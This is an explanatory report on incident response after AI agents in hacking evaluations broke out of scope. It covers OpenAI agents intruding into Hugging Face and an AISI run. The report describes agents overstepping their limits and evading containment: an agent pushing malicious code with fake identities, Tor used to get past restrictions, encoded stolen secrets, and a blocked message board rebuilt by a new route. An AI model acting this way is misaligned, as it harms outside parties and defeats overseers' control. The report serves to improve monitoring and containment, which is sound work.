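Hugging Face used analysis agents to reconstruct the timeline from the log, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It hasn't published an error rate, and METR found its own analysis agents unreliable on similar material, so the findings may contain errors.

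Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial models hosted by other companies (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze). Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An incident response plan should therefore name a model that the operator can run itself and has already tested on real attack logs.

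The agents had also encoded much of the data they moved. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, and the analysts found the rest after working out the encoding. If Hugging Face had relied on the first search alone to decide which credentials to revoke, it could have left the other three-quarters in use.

### UK AISI: an alert on Tor traffic

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The incident didn't involve an escape from a sandbox.

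The out-of-scope activity began on July 25. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through the Tor anonymity network, which the agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI gives only the date the activity began, so the detection delay was between 2 and 3.5 days.

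AISI was partly lucky to catch the traffic, which its general security monitoring detected after the fact. It had no monitor built to follow the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had used only ordinary connections to GitHub, the security monitoring might have detected nothing unusual.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated transcript scans and expert reading, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

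AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### What outsiders found

During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents uploaded 544 objects, including tools, command output and stolen files, to two public repositories over about eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12. The vendor behind the SC Media article had automatically catalogued both repositories, but it doesn't claim in the article to have recognized at the time whose agents were using them.

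Outsiders have also discovered activity that OpenAI had missed or not fully described. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports evidence from independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by May 13 and sent unusual files to the company's servers. Other researchers thought the agents seemed to be looking for ways in, though they saw no evidence of a breach at that point. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face token on May 13 to look for a file, but the probing appeared to go further than that.

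Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this in May could have prevented the July intrusion. An alert on May 13 might have done so, but only if OpenAI had responded differently than it did less than two weeks later, when an internal team saw forbidden internet access. That discovery didn't prevent the intrusion.

Two unnamed people also told Reuters that OpenAI learned of its agents' role in malicious activity on RubyGems, a public package repository, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. If they are right, OpenAI's monitoring missed that case. AISI notes that Anthropic has also reported recent incidents.

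### Failures to record, detect, interpret and act

Monitoring can fail because nobody recorded an event, no alert or person picked it out of the records, people misunderstood it, or they understood it and let it continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, which are two failures that need different remedies.

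| Event | Detected? | Understood? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, message board and internet access, May | Yes, by an internal team | Not by the leaders of incident response | No action reported |
| OpenAI, administrator accounts, June 26 | Only after the outage | Yes, once found | Yes, after nine days |
| OpenAI, port sweep, June 27 | Yes | Largely | No, the evaluation continued |
| OpenAI, compromised mirror, July 5 | Yes, because the mirror failed | Partly | Yes, but evaluations resumed two days later |
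| OpenAI, internet access, July 8 to 13 | No alert reported | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, identity calls, July 19 | Yes | Yes, after investigation | Yes, after five and a half hours |
| Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Yes, by several systems | Late | Yes, by cutting network access |
| AISI, Tor traffic, July 28 | Yes, after about three days | Yes, very quickly | Yes, within an hour |

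**Recording** was the smallest problem at OpenAI, which could later date most events to the minute. The main gap was in attributing events to individual runs, because so many runs shared a credential. Satter and colleagues also cite one unnamed person who said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. That would be a serious recording failure, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence.

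**Detection** failed on June 26 and again from July 8. The transcripts of these runs contained plenty of evidence, but OpenAI had concentrated its transcript monitoring on internal coding. It could also have used the difficulty of the tasks to decide which runs to watch. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks were therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as solved ones:

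(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

AISI's incident partly fits this pattern. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules, though agents also overstepped when they had the right instructions. An operator who can't review every run could start with runs on tasks that no model has solved.

Activity is particularly hard to interpret in a hacking test because the permitted work looks like an attack. A port sweep of the assigned target is normal, but not one of the company's research network. Responders need a written list of the machines each evaluation may touch, or they may dismiss real attacks as part of the test.

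**Action** failed most clearly on June 27. By then, responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the mirror to reach the rest of the network, so a better detector would have added little that they needed to know. OpenAI claims that its August monitor would have caught the intrusion a day early, but earlier detection would not have fixed a decision like the one made that day.

The missed opportunities in May and June may also have affected OpenAI's internal research model, which OpenAI trained while agents had the message board and internet access. In July, agents based on this model rebuilt the board by a different method after OpenAI had blocked the old one.

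### Paging, stopping and cleaning up

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes when its transcript monitors find something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

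This 30-minute rule would require a pause when people are unsure. On June 27, responders had confirmed what the agents were doing, so they could not have called the alert false, and the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. With an hour for notification and review, the rule would have led to a pause at about 13:03 on July 19, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

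Pausing on uncertain evidence is often worth the cost. Let C be the cost of a pause, H the cost of letting a real incident continue, and p the chance that the alert is real. Pausing is cheaper on average if

pH > C, or p > C/H.

If a pause costs $10,000 and a real incident would cost $1 million, the operator should pause whenever the probability that an alert is real is above 1 percent. By that standard, even Snowflake's October detector, which was right about 3.4 percent of the time, would justify a pause for each alert. These costs are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. The number of alerts also matters. A team that has to pause 50 runs a day will soon look for ways around the rule, so it makes sense to page someone only for the most severe alerts.

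**Weekend cover** also matters because agents keep working through the weekend. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the intrusion at Hugging Face also took place largely over a weekend. Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Developers should decide before an incident who has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI is defining who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. Restart approval needs particular attention because OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations two days after discovering the compromised mirror, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

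Stopping every relevant run also requires knowing where they all are. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved, but it found and shut down another version on July 29, ten days after the alert. It is now building tools that can find and stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

Revoking credentials is a separate step from stopping the runs. Responders began stopping the runs more than seven hours before they deleted the administrator account from the afternoon of July 19. Revoking tokens one at a time doesn't help much if an intruder has the key that signs them, because the intruder can make new ones. OpenAI's agents had such a key from July 13. The operator should replace the signing key first and make the service reject everything signed with the old one.

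Preserving evidence helped to identify the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the stolen credentials and call Hugging Face if it had deleted the files in the outside storage account. But copying everything before cutting off an intruder leaves the intruder active in the meantime. Isolating the machines first, as AISI did, stops the activity and keeps the disks available for investigation.

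### Whether containment matters more than detection

Some security engineers regard the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a failure of isolation. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but let them all reach a shared component with network access. He calls this bad design because developers of browsers and other modern sandboxes have long assumed that an attacker will eventually get through one barrier and have built others behind it.

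The delays in 2026 support this argument. Blocking a connection works immediately and doesn't depend on an on-call engineer's judgement, while OpenAI's alerts came days after the acts that mattered most. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package mirror from this research environment and initially denied all outbound network access. Taking these steps in June would have protected Hugging Face more reliably than any alert could have.

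Ordinary permission settings mattered at Hugging Face as well. According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters because someone had assigned its account to the wrong group. Correcting the assignment beforehand would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the intrusion.

But containment also failed repeatedly. OpenAI's rebuilt mirror blocked the known routes, but agents found another within two days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Some evaluations also need access that an operator would otherwise block. AISI wanted to know what models could do with internet access, and it is now building finer network controls intended to keep its tests realistic.

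Instructions to the agent can reduce the number of attempts that containment or detection has to handle. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt of its commercial coding product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99 percent. AISI's agents had no specific instruction against social engineering. Adding one takes almost no effort, though an operator shouldn't rely on the agent to follow it.

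Removing a connection that a sandbox doesn't need is clearly better than monitoring it. Where a shared service has to stay, the requests it rejects are useful warnings. The rebuilt mirror rejected three requests for outside addresses 35 hours before agents reached the internet, and someone could have asked which run was making them.
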